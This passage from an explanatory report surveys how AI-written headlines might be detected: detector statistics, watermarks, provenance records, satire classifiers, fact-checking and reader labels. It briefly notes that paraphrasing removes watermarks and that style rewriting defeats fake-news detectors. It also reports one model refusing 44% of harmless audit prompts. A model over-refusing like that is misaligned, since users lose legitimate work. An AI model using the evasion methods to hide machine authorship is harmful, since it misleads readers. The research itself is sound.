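Some detectors are classifiers trained on thousands of human and machine texts to tell the two apart. Grover's developers converted it into one. The classifiers that McCutcheon and Brogly used were trained for a different task, rating the quality of news sites. Other detectors need no such training. They use a language model to calculate the average probability of the tokens in a text. Models mostly produce probable tokens, so a high average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

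An average is only reliable if it covers many tokens. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested this on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, some taken from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews and others written by two small open models. The simplest of their three detectors used GPT-2 to calculate the average. In passages of 200 tokens, its results correspond to a typical probability of 3.1% per token for human text and 5.0% for machine text. In passages of ten tokens, the figures were 0.42% and 0.47%. Both probabilities were lower in the short passages, probably because the first words of any passage are hard to predict, and the difference between them almost disappeared. The scores of individual human passages also varied about three times as much as they did at 200 tokens.

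Janga and Zhan then set each detector's cut-off separately for each passage length, so that it would wrongly flag 5% of human-written passages. Binoculars, which compares the estimates of two related models, performed best of the three.

| Length in tokens | Machine text caught by GPT-2 average | Machine text caught by Binoculars | Human text Binoculars flagged with the 200-token cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
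| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% | 6.8% |

On ten-token passages, the GPT-2 detector caught 3.7% of the machine-written ones, so flagging 5% of all passages at random would have worked better. Binoculars did about twice as well as chance, which is still not good enough to be useful. If 100 of the 1,000 headlines in a feed were machine-written, Binoculars would flag about 11 of those and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so four out of five flagged headlines would be human-written.

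The last column shows the effect of using a cut-off chosen for long texts. At 200 tokens, a cut-off that flags 5% of human passages lies 1.645 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the human average. Scores for ten tokens are spread about 4.5 times as widely, a factor of √(200/10), so the same cut-off lies only 0.37 standard deviations above the average. In theory, 36% of human passages would then exceed it, and Janga and Zhan measured 29%. They suggest that detectors should return "not enough text" at lengths where they can't perform well. If detectors had to catch at least half of the machine-written passages to return a result, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would qualify.

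Error rates also depend on the kind of text. With the same cut-off for all three sources, the GPT-2 detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages. An error rate measured on essays or encyclopedia entries may therefore not hold for headlines, which use clipped grammar.

Other recent tests also suggest that short machine-written texts are hard to detect. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector lost accuracy when essays of about 300 words were cut to as few as 50. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, was the most robust, but even its performance on very short texts was very limited. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) found the same difficulty with essays limited to 64 words. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts that the software missed were most often 14 words long, about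 the length of a headline. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that accuracy on social media messages rose with length, and that text from larger models tended to be harder to detect. Text from a leading chatbot may therefore be harder to detect than text from the small models in Janga and Zhan's test.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram, which NewsGuard uses to find content farms, can be much more accurate on whole articles. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, cite an outside test in which Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human texts. But the newspaper articles they checked with it averaged 787 tokens, about 50 times the length of a headline. A better detector can make more use of the evidence in a text, but a headline of about 16 tokens contains very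 little evidence.

### How a watermark works

A watermark adds evidence to the text that a machine wrote it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a method that many later researchers have built on. Before the model writes each token, software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the same token always gives the same division. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The model still draws its next token at random, but green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.

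Anyone who has the formula can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model. The test is:

z = (*G* − *gT*) ÷ √(*T* × *g* × (1 − *g*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green tokens and *g* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about *gT* green tokens by chance, and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds *gT*.

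If a quarter of the vocabulary is green (*g* = 0.25) and the bonus makes half of the model's tokens green, a 16-token headline would have eight green tokens where chance predicts four, so *z* is 4 ÷ √3, or about 2.3. A 400-token article would have 200 where chance predicts 100, so *z* is 100 ÷ √75, or about 11.5. The share of green tokens is the same, but the article's *z* is five times as high because the article is 25 times as long.

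If software flagged every headline with a *z* of 2.3 or more, it would wrongly flag about 1% of human headlines, or 10,000 in a million, by the usual bell-curve approximation. That estimate is too low for so few tokens. The exact chance that a human headline of 16 tokens contains eight or more green ones is 2.7%, or 27,000 in a million. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that this test flags unmarked text more often than its formula predicts, even at 200 tokens.

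Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of *z* = 4, which a headline of 16 tokens reaches only with 11 green ones. The exact chances for the two cut-offs are:

| Green tokens needed, out of 16 | Watermarked headlines caught | Human headlines wrongly flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 27,000 |
| 11 | 11% | 285 |

For 400-token articles, a cut-off of *z* = 4 would catch practically every watermarked text and wrongly flag fewer than 100 in a million human-written ones, but no cut-off can achieve both rates for a headline.

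### Why headlines leave a watermark little room

These calculations assume that the bonus can make half the tokens green, which is only possible where the model has more than one likely word to choose from. In the earlier example, "Local man elected", "mayor" had a score of 4 and "chairman" 3. If only "chairman" is green and the bonus is 2, its probability rises from 26% to 72%. But after "in the wake", "of" might have a score of 10 and the next-best word 3. Giving the second word the same bonus reduces the probability of "of" only from 99.9% to 99.3%, so the software will nearly always write "of", whichever list it is on.

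In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a watermarked passage about the Bee Gees had a *z* of 12.7, while a hockey report with a fixed format for dates and times reached only 2.4. News headlines are closer to the hockey report because they rely on stock phrases, and the story determines the names, the numbers and most of the verbs in an accurate headline.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026), an online guide, marks eight of the 55 words in a sample paragraph as ones that could easily have been different. At that rate, a 13-word headline would have about two. Even if the watermark always made both green, and the other 14 tokens were green a quarter of the time, the headline would average 5.5 green tokens, for a *z* of about 0.9. Many human-written headlines would score higher.

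On the same assumptions, about 22 headlines from one account would together reach a *z* of 4, so software could look for accounts that post machine-written headlines instead of judging each headline. However, a pair of words always gets the same colour, so if "Barack Obama" happens to be green, an account that constantly writes about Obama will look watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, which leaves fewer tokens to count. Pooling headlines works only if the account used the same watermarked model for most of its posts.

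### Watermarks in use

Google's SynthID Text, which has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, replaces the simple bonus with a kind of tournament between possible next words. The winner depends on a secret key and the words just before it. In its *SynthID* documentation for developers, Google warns that the watermark is less effective on factual answers, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The detector can also return "uncertain" instead of a yes or a no. When Google released the tool to outside developers, it acknowledged that short texts limit its effectiveness, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI tool lets developers watermark and detect text*.

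Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID Text for its Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that detection "doesn't work well on small samples" and that the watermark can't act where a fact determines the next word. For example, in a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists very short passages among the cases in which a text by Claude may carry no detectable mark. According to the same page, the detector is in private preview, and media organisations and fact-checkers can apply to use it.

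OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, which watermarks text for users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. If the evidence grows with the square root of the length, as it does in the green-list formula, the detector would catch only about 8% of 16-token headlines. The European code of practice that prompted these launches doesn't require watermarks on text under 200 tokens, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act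 Unpacked #33* (2026) explains. A headline on a long machine-written article carries the mark along with the rest of the text, but a headline copied alone into a post contains too little of the mark to detect reliably.

People can also remove a watermark. In August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it already had a watermark detector but conceded that evading it was "trivial", for instance by having another model rewrite the text (The Decoder, 2024). The company also worried about the effect on people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language.

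Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark. To check a headline of unknown origin, a social network would have to run every company's test, and the false alarms would add up. If five tests each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written headlines, about 5% of those headlines would fail at least one.

Outsiders can't easily check for a watermark without the company's key, as Desyatirikov (2026) found in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. The audit had Claude models write out a long number and then one of four fruits. A watermark should shift the choice of fruit in a way that depends on the preceding digits. Claude Fable 5.1, which carries Anthropic's watermark, showed such a shift, and two other Claude models that were presumably unmarked at the time did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov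 had set in advance and made the planned verdict inconclusive. In a separate check, an unmarked model from another company produced a shift of similar size, so such a shift does not prove that a watermark is present. A newspaper that wants to test a suspicious text therefore needs the cooperation of the company whose model may have written it.

Open models, which anyone can download, need not carry a watermark. SynthID Text is a step between the calculation of the scores and the drawing of a token, and whoever runs the model decides whether to include it. Google publishes the code so that developers can add it, but a content farm has no reason to. Researchers have also trained watermarks into a model's parameters, but the developer would have to choose to do so, and older unmarked models would still be available. McCutcheon and Brogly's 14 models, which wrote thousands of fake headlines an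 hour on one graphics card, would be good enough for most purposes. A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a headline.

### Signed records for text and pictures

Provenance data doesn't depend on wording, so a short headline should be no harder to sign than a long article. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Software or a camera that follows it attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file. If someone alters the file without signing it again, the signature no longer matches. But anybody can delete the record, and the file then looks the same as one that never had a record.

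A headline in a post is only a string of characters, with no obvious place to store a record of its origin. One option in C2PA's guidance is to keep the record in a separate database. Software then has to find the right record from the words alone, and any number of people may have posted the same words.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) describe another option, which is to hide the record in the text itself. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", one for every possible value of a byte, so software can write any record as a run of them. A record of 2,000 bytes would add 2,000 invisible characters to a headline of perhaps 80 letters. A social network might strip them out or count them towards its length limit, and retyping the headline would lose them. The scheme could help an honest publisher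 prove that it wrote a headline, but a forger would not use it.

Pictures of headlines, like the fake Tagesschau posts, have more room for a mark. Claude attaches C2PA records to the image files it makes, but Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot, changing the format or saving the file again can remove them. SynthID also has a version for images, which changes the picture itself, so its mark has a better chance of surviving a screenshot. OpenAI offers the public a tool for identifying images that its models made.

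None of this exposes a forger who uses an ordinary graphics program to put a machine-written headline under the Tagesschau's logo. The photograph in such a post may be genuine and carry accurate records, but those records don't cover the words added on top.

Provenance data is more useful for confirming real posts. If the Tagesschau signed every graphic it published, a forger could copy the logo but not the signature. A social network could check the signature and show readers the result. This would also help an outlet when a politician calls its genuine report fake. But it works only if outlets sign everything and social networks keep that data when people upload files. Until then, a missing signature is no reason to doubt a post.

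### Machine-written news can be true

Even a perfect detector would identify only who or what wrote the words, so it would not flag a lie that a person had typed by hand. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's watermark if the press office had used Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a watermark to register. Claude chooses every word of a translation, though, so an accurate report by a human journalist would carry the watermark once Claude had translated it.

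Many real news stories now contain machine-written text. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in total. False alarms can't explain much of this, because at an error rate of 0.08%, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 150 articles, and it flagged about 17,000. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but on a separate set of 1,000 news articles, its results matched those of a rival detector, GPTZero, 88% of the time.

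The figure is more than a year old, so the share is probably higher by now. It also covers articles, not headlines, and no detector could count machine-written headlines reliably, for the reasons above. The share of headlines written by machine may well be larger than the share of articles, since an editor can ask a model to write the headline for an article that a reporter wrote unaided.

Authorship is somewhat related to accuracy. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and such claims were 8.2 times as likely in these articles as in human ones. An editor could reasonably use a detector to decide which articles to check first. But an editor can't tell from the label whether a particular article is accurate, since most of the flagged articles contained no invented claims.

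If a social network treated machine-written news as false news, some publishers would be affected far more than others. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them from Spanish-language outlets in the United States. A filter based on authorship would therefore remove a disproportionate share of local and Spanish-language news, and would leave false stories written by people in place.

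## Can software tell true, false and satirical headlines apart?

To catch false headlines, whether people or machines wrote them, software has to judge the headline itself. It can examine the wording for signs of a joke or a fabrication, or look up whether the event happened.

### Signs of a joke

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists features that make satire recognisable, including invented events in a formal style and pairings that conflict with common sense. One of its examples, from The Onion, is "Father spends joyful afternoon throwing son around backyard". The words are all ordinary, but "son" is unexpected after "throwing", so a language model trained on news would give it a low probability.

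They turned this into a method by training two small language models, one on 67,512 true articles and one on 6,358 satirical ones. They then measured how badly each model predicted each sentence of a new article. Their "surprise score" is the −log *p* penalty used in training, averaged over the words in the sentence. A true sentence should get a lower score from the model trained on true news, and a satirical sentence should get a lower score from the model trained on satire.

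| Sentence | Score from true-news model | Score from satire model |
|---|---|---|
| True: a footballer rescues Manchester United in injury time | 5.86 | 7.93 |
| Satire: a man's job is raking ocean waves flat | 6.59 | 6.48 |
| Satire: a man learns about *Der Spiegel* from a celebrity news programme | 6.21 | 6.45 |

For the football sentence, the true-news model's typical probability per word was about eight times the satire model's. For the sentence about the man raking waves, the satire model's probability was only 12% higher than the true-news model's, and for the third sentence it was lower. Satire copies the style of news, so a model trained on news predicts much of it well. The satire model was also trained on less than a tenth as many articles.

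Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the scores of all the sentences in an article. They gave a classifier the mean, median, variance and range of each model's scores, plus the number of sentences, for nine numbers in total. It classified 96.8% of the test articles correctly, though calling every article true would have scored 90%. The method would be poorly suited to headlines, which they had removed from the data. A headline is usually one sentence, so the mean and median of its scores are the same, the variance and range are zero, and only two of the nine numbers are useful.

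*Benchmarking Foundation Models on Exceptional Cases* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on a mixture of Onion articles and "Not The Onion" articles, which are real stories that sound invented. GPT-4o recognised 97% of the real stories in the longest fifth of the articles but 84% in the shortest fifth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% and 69%. These models were usually better at recognising The Onion's own articles, perhaps partly because some had been in their training data.

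### Learning the publisher instead of the joke

Researchers usually label satire by publisher rather than by hand, counting everything from The Onion as satire and everything from a newspaper as news, so a classifier can score well just by recognising the publisher. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, using about 330,000 articles from 15 German websites. In a story from the satirical site Der Postillon, their classifier gave most weight to "dpo", the site's parody of the news agency dpa, which would not help it detect satire from any other site.

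They then added a second program that tried to name the publisher from the classifier's internal summary of the article. They trained the classifier to detect satire while making the publisher as hard as possible for the second program to identify. The new version ignored "dpo". In a story about a proposal to let refugees bring their families only if the mothers-in-law came too, it gave most weight to the joke.

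The classifier detected satire almost as well as before. Its F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if software catches most of the satire and rarely flags anything else, fell from 66.5 to 66.0, while the second program's score for naming publishers fell from 49.3 to 39.5. When McHardy and colleagues increased the pressure until the publisher score reached zero, the satire score dropped to 56.6, so some of the same clues seem to indicate both the publisher and satire.

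They also criticised the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later used. Its training and test sets contained different satirical sites but the same ordinary news sites. A classifier could therefore learn the habits of a few news organisations and label everything else satire, so the 96.8% figure may be too high.

A test is fairer when its publishers are different from those in the training data, and headlines are then much harder to classify than articles. On *FreSaDa* (Ionescu and Chifu, 2021), a collection of French news and satire, the best model correctly labelled 97.5% of full articles but only 74.1% of headlines, where guessing would give 50%. Months, weekdays and years were among the strongest signs of real news, and they appear more often in articles than in headlines.

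Fake-news detectors have the same weakness. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular dataset whose true articles all come from Reuters. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. Removing the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles lowered a simple classifier's F1 only from 99.4 to 98.1, because Reuters' style runs through the whole text. Verma then took three classifiers trained on this data and tested them on short, headline-like claims that PolitiFact had checked. Given one true claim and one false one, they rated the false one as more suspicious only 54% to 57% of the time.

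Results on short texts can look better than they are. In *WISE*, Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025) trained small models to separate satire from fake news in 20,000 Reddit titles averaging 83 characters. The best model classified 87.6% of titles correctly. But the researchers split the titles at random between training and testing, so titles from the same source could appear in both, and part of the score may come from recognising the source.

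Deceivers can also change their style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites research in which language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, cutting the F1 scores of leading detectors by up to 38%. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses a version of this attack in which a model rewrites false articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. The facts stay the same, so a detector that changes its verdict must have been relying on style.

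Software also can't tell from wording alone why somebody wrote a headline. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for finding viral misinformation, notes that satire and misinformation both use emotional language, villains and claims that nobody can disprove. The tool can flag an ironic text as uncertain but can't determine whether it is a joke. Its developers consider this a limit of any software that sees only the text.

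### Newer models and single sentences

Large language models know far more about the world than these classifiers, but they still have difficulty recognising satire from one sentence. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. They used Romanian sentences that people had labelled as satirical or factual, with general tags in place of the names of people, places and organisations. They then replaced some words with English, German, French or Italian ones, as bilingual speakers might, and had people pick out 391 good examples. The scores are F1, averaged over satirical and factual sentences.

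| Model | Romanian sentences | Mixed-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained further on this data | 78.3 | 72.6 |

GPT-6 Astra, by far the most capable model in the table, did no better than much smaller ones, probably because it lacked information rather than ability. If a tag meaning "person" replaced "God" in "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder", nobody could tell it was a joke. The differences between models are also uncertain because the 391 mixed-language sentences come from only 50 originals. The further training helped Gemma a great deal, but may also have taught it the habits of the outlets in the dataset.

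A real feed shows the names, and a chatbot with web access can search for the headline. If the search leads to The Onion's website, the chatbot doesn't need to understand the joke. Searching is more reliable than judging the style, but it fails if someone has rewritten the joke, as the site that copied Christopher Blair's story apparently did with ChatGPT.

### How automated fact-checking works

A program that checks facts has to do what a human fact-checker does. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) list the main tasks in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. Applied to the fake Tagesschau post about the German chancellor, they would work like this:

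1. **Extract the claim.** The software reduces the post to a statement it can check, such as "Friedrich Merz has resigned as chancellor".
2. **Search for evidence.** It looks for news reports, official statements and existing fact-checks about Merz and a resignation.
3. **Compare.** For each result, a language model decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or is about something else. A report that Merz had chaired a cabinet meeting after the supposed resignation would contradict it.
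4. **Give a verdict.** The software labels the claim true, false or unproven, and explains why with links to the evidence.

Each step can introduce errors. Extracting the claim from a satirical headline removes the joke, as happened when the survey researchers paraphrased The Babylon Bee. The software may then correctly label the claim false without noting that it came from a comedy site. In the comparison step, an old article can seem to contradict a true report of a recent change.

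Web search makes the biggest difference to how well software judges headlines. While developing a chatbot for the experiment described below, researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested GPT-4o on a few news items. With only the headline and no web search, it never gave a correct verdict and declined to answer in 71% to 93% of cases, depending on the instructions. With web search, it was right about 79% of the time.

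### When no report exists yet

The search can't help with a false story that is only a few minutes old, because nobody has had time to deny it. Finding no other reports is weak evidence that a story is false, since a true one might not have any yet. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the surprising posts on a feed are true and that other outlets have covered 5% of the true ones after ten minutes. If the software finds no coverage of a post, the chance that it is true falls only from 50% to 49%. A day later, when other outlets have covered 95% of the true ones, finding no coverage reduces the chance to about 5%.

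Most of the harm from a false headline may happen soon after it is posted. *Demystifying Neural Fake News via Linguistic Feature-Based Interpretation* (Aich, Bhattacharya and Parde, 2022) cites an estimate that viral claims do more than half of their spreading within ten minutes of being posted.

The size of the event also affects how much the software can learn by waiting for other reports. If a chancellor really resigned, every German newspaper would report it within minutes, so a lack of other reports would soon be good evidence against the Tagesschau post. But a small-town council vote might never get a second report, so waiting might not give the software any more evidence.

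In some cases the only evidence available is false. On the evening of the Southport murders, a search for "Ali Al-Shakati" would probably have found Channel3 Now's article and posts repeating the name, but no correction. Software that counted supporting sources would have favoured the false name. It could have given more weight to established outlets, but none of them had confirmed or denied the name, so the best verdict it could have justified was "unproven".

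### Why most warnings can be wrong

When few headlines are false, most of a good tool's warnings can be wrong, as can most of a suspicious reader's doubts. If 50 of 1,000 headlines are false, a tool that is right 90% of the time about both true and false headlines would correctly flag about 45 false ones and wrongly flag about 95 true ones.

| | Tool flags as false | Tool passes as true |
|---|---|---|
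| 50 false headlines | 45 | 5 |
| 950 true headlines | 95 | 855 |

The tool flags 140 headlines, but only 45 of them (32%) are false. For at least half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 45 true headlines, an error rate of 4.7%.

Whether this is good enough depends on what happens to flagged headlines. A human fact-checker who read only the 140 flagged headlines would find 45 of the 50 false ones and skip 86% of the reading. But if a social network automatically hid everything the tool flagged, it would hide two true stories for every false one.

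Real tools can do worse. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, check 40 political headlines. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it also labelled four of the 20 true ones as false. At those rates, it would flag 45 false and 190 true headlines out of the 1,000, so only 19% of its flags would be correct. Forty headlines are too few to measure the rates precisely, and this model had no web search.

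### Do AI fact-checks help readers?

DeVerna and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers helped readers. They published their study plan in advance and first released the results as a preprint in 2023. A representative group of 2,159 Americans saw the 40 headlines, and each person said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, could click to see them, or saw fact-checks written by people.

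ChatGPT's fact-checks did not widen the gap between readers' belief in true and false headlines. The gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller among people who had to see the fact-checks than in the group without them, though this difference could be due to chance. Fact-checks by people widened the gap by 18 points, almost entirely because readers believed more of the true headlines.

A tool that caught 90% of the false headlines could fail to help because readers gained most from learning that true stories were true, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. It was uncertain about 13 others, often because it had no information about the event. Calling the remaining four false lowered belief in them by 12.8 points, and its uncertainty about two false headlines raised belief in those by 9.1 points. People may have taken "possible, but I have no information" as mild support.

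The people who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were also more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly labelled false. But people who choose to see the answers may be more inclined to believe the headlines anyway.

AI help has worked better when the software had evidence and could respond to a person's reasons. The MIT researchers cite a study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. In follow-up research, the effect disappeared when researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

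They built on that work in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in April 2026. They studied 67 people from the United States and Britain in three sessions, held at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and Google searches, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

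With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When they started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. However, the researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. The study therefore shows the effect of consulting a checker that is nearly always right, and the gain would probably be smaller with one that made more mistakes.

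The benefit didn't carry over to new items. Participants' accuracy on new items after talking to the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They had become worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed. Some noticed a change in their own behaviour, and one wrote in the last week, "I was fairly passive in this process".

Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants came to rely on the chatbot. But no comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so participants might have got worse because they tired of the study. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. The evidence that participants failed to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lost a skill, and any loss may have disappeared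 by the next session.

Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting new fakes afterwards, though the correlation was modest (0.29) and one of many the researchers calculated. They suggest that a chatbot that asks questions might teach people more than one that gives the answer, but they did not test this.

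## Do labels help readers?

Few people will discuss a headline with a fact-checking chatbot. They are more likely to see a label, a few words that a platform attaches to a post. Three kinds of label are common. "AI-generated" is about who or what wrote the text, "false" is about whether the event happened, and "satire" is about whether the writer meant it seriously. A headline may need any combination of them.

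| Headline | "AI-generated" | "False" | "Satire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's "Netanyahu arrested" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Onion's "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lie that somebody typed by hand | No | Yes | No |
| An accurate report that Claude translated | Yes | No | No |

If a platform put only "AI-generated" on "Netanyahu arrested", it would leave out the most important fact, that nobody had arrested him.

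### What "AI-generated" does to a headline

Before ChatGPT existed, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues tested an AI label on news headlines in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022). They showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false, and attributed each to either a human reporter or an "AI reporter", described as software that turns data into news with little or no human involvement. The attributions were arbitrary, so any difference in belief came from the label.

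In the first experiment, each person saw only one kind of attribution. People who saw "AI reporter" rated the headlines 0.076 points less accurate on a scale from 1 to 4, and the drop appeared for 41 of the 42 headlines. In the second experiment, each person saw both kinds, and the drop was 0.145 points, probably because the contrast made the label more noticeable. The paper reports these drops as "7.6pp" and "14.5pp", which makes them look about three times as large as they are.

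The "AI reporter" label lowered the credibility of true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it did not help people tell them apart. Longoni and colleagues attributed the drop to low trust in AI reporters, which participants rated 2.57 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.30 for human reporters. However, the study compared "AI reporter" with "human reporter", and posts on social media aren't normally labeled as human-written.

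Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, compared labelled headlines with unlabelled ones in two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, in 2023, almost 2,000 Americans each saw 16 stories laid out like Facebook posts, with a headline and a picture but no publisher. Eight were true stories from mainstream outlets, and eight were false ones from fact-checking sites. Participants saw each story with either its original headline or one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Half rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them, both on scales from 1 to 6. Altay and Gilardi randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups.

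| Group | Eight AI-written headlines | Eight human-written headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No labels | No labels |
| Correct labels | "AI-generated" on all eight | No labels |
| Missing labels | "AI-generated" on four | No labels |
| Noisy labels | "AI-generated" on four | "AI-generated" wrongly on four |
| "False" labels | "False" on the four false ones | "False" on the four false ones |

When all the AI-written headlines carried the label, their ratings fell by 0.17 points. Belief fell by 0.21 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points, though the drop in willingness to share could be due to chance. Ratings of human-written headlines that wrongly carried the label fell about as much. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

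Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the original headlines for the same stories. Labelling roughly cancelled out this advantage, so a labelled ChatGPT headline was about as credible as an unlabelled human-written one.

A label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally doesn't help readers tell them apart. If most machine-written headlines on a real feed are true, the label would mostly make readers doubt true ones.

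"False" labels lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times the effect of the AI labels. Altay and Gilardi also give this comparison as 9.33 percentage points against 2.66. People are therefore more suspicious of a headline labelled "AI-generated", but they don't take the label to mean "false". The labels did not change participants' trust in news or journalists. The quiz at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lowered trust slightly, but unlike a label, it showed readers how often fakes fooled them.

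### What readers think the label means

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find the reason for the distrust. About 3,000 Americans and Britons each rated ten headlines. Some saw no labels, some saw labels without an explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated".

| Definition participants read | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 points |
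| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No measurable effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No measurable effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |

The unexplained label had almost the same effect as the most extreme definition. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people who see "AI-generated" assume that no human was involved. When they asked participants what the label meant, the most common answer was that AI had written the whole article. The wording may have encouraged this in the first experiment, where the label read "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence", but people made the same assumption in the second, where it read "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence". Participants were wrong, because ChatGPT had written only the headlines and one-sentence introductions,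 based on existing articles.

A newspaper that uses a model to shorten its headlines may look no more credible than a content farm if both carry the same label. A label that explains what the model did solves this problem, but learning that AI only polished the text gives readers no new reason to doubt a false headline.

Publishers may also be able to limit the damage from labels by listing the AI's sources. Altay and Gilardi cite an American study by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon in which an AI label lowered people's trust in whole articles. The loss was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the sources the AI had used. Such a list would be hard to fit beside a headline in a feed, but a link to the original report would take little space.

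### Why other experiments disagree

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support, from 0 to 100, for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

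The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, a negligible difference. They moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, which could also be due to chance. Ratings of the message's accuracy and people's willingness to share it did not differ significantly either. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed AI had written the message, so they had noticed the label. Only older people reacted noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

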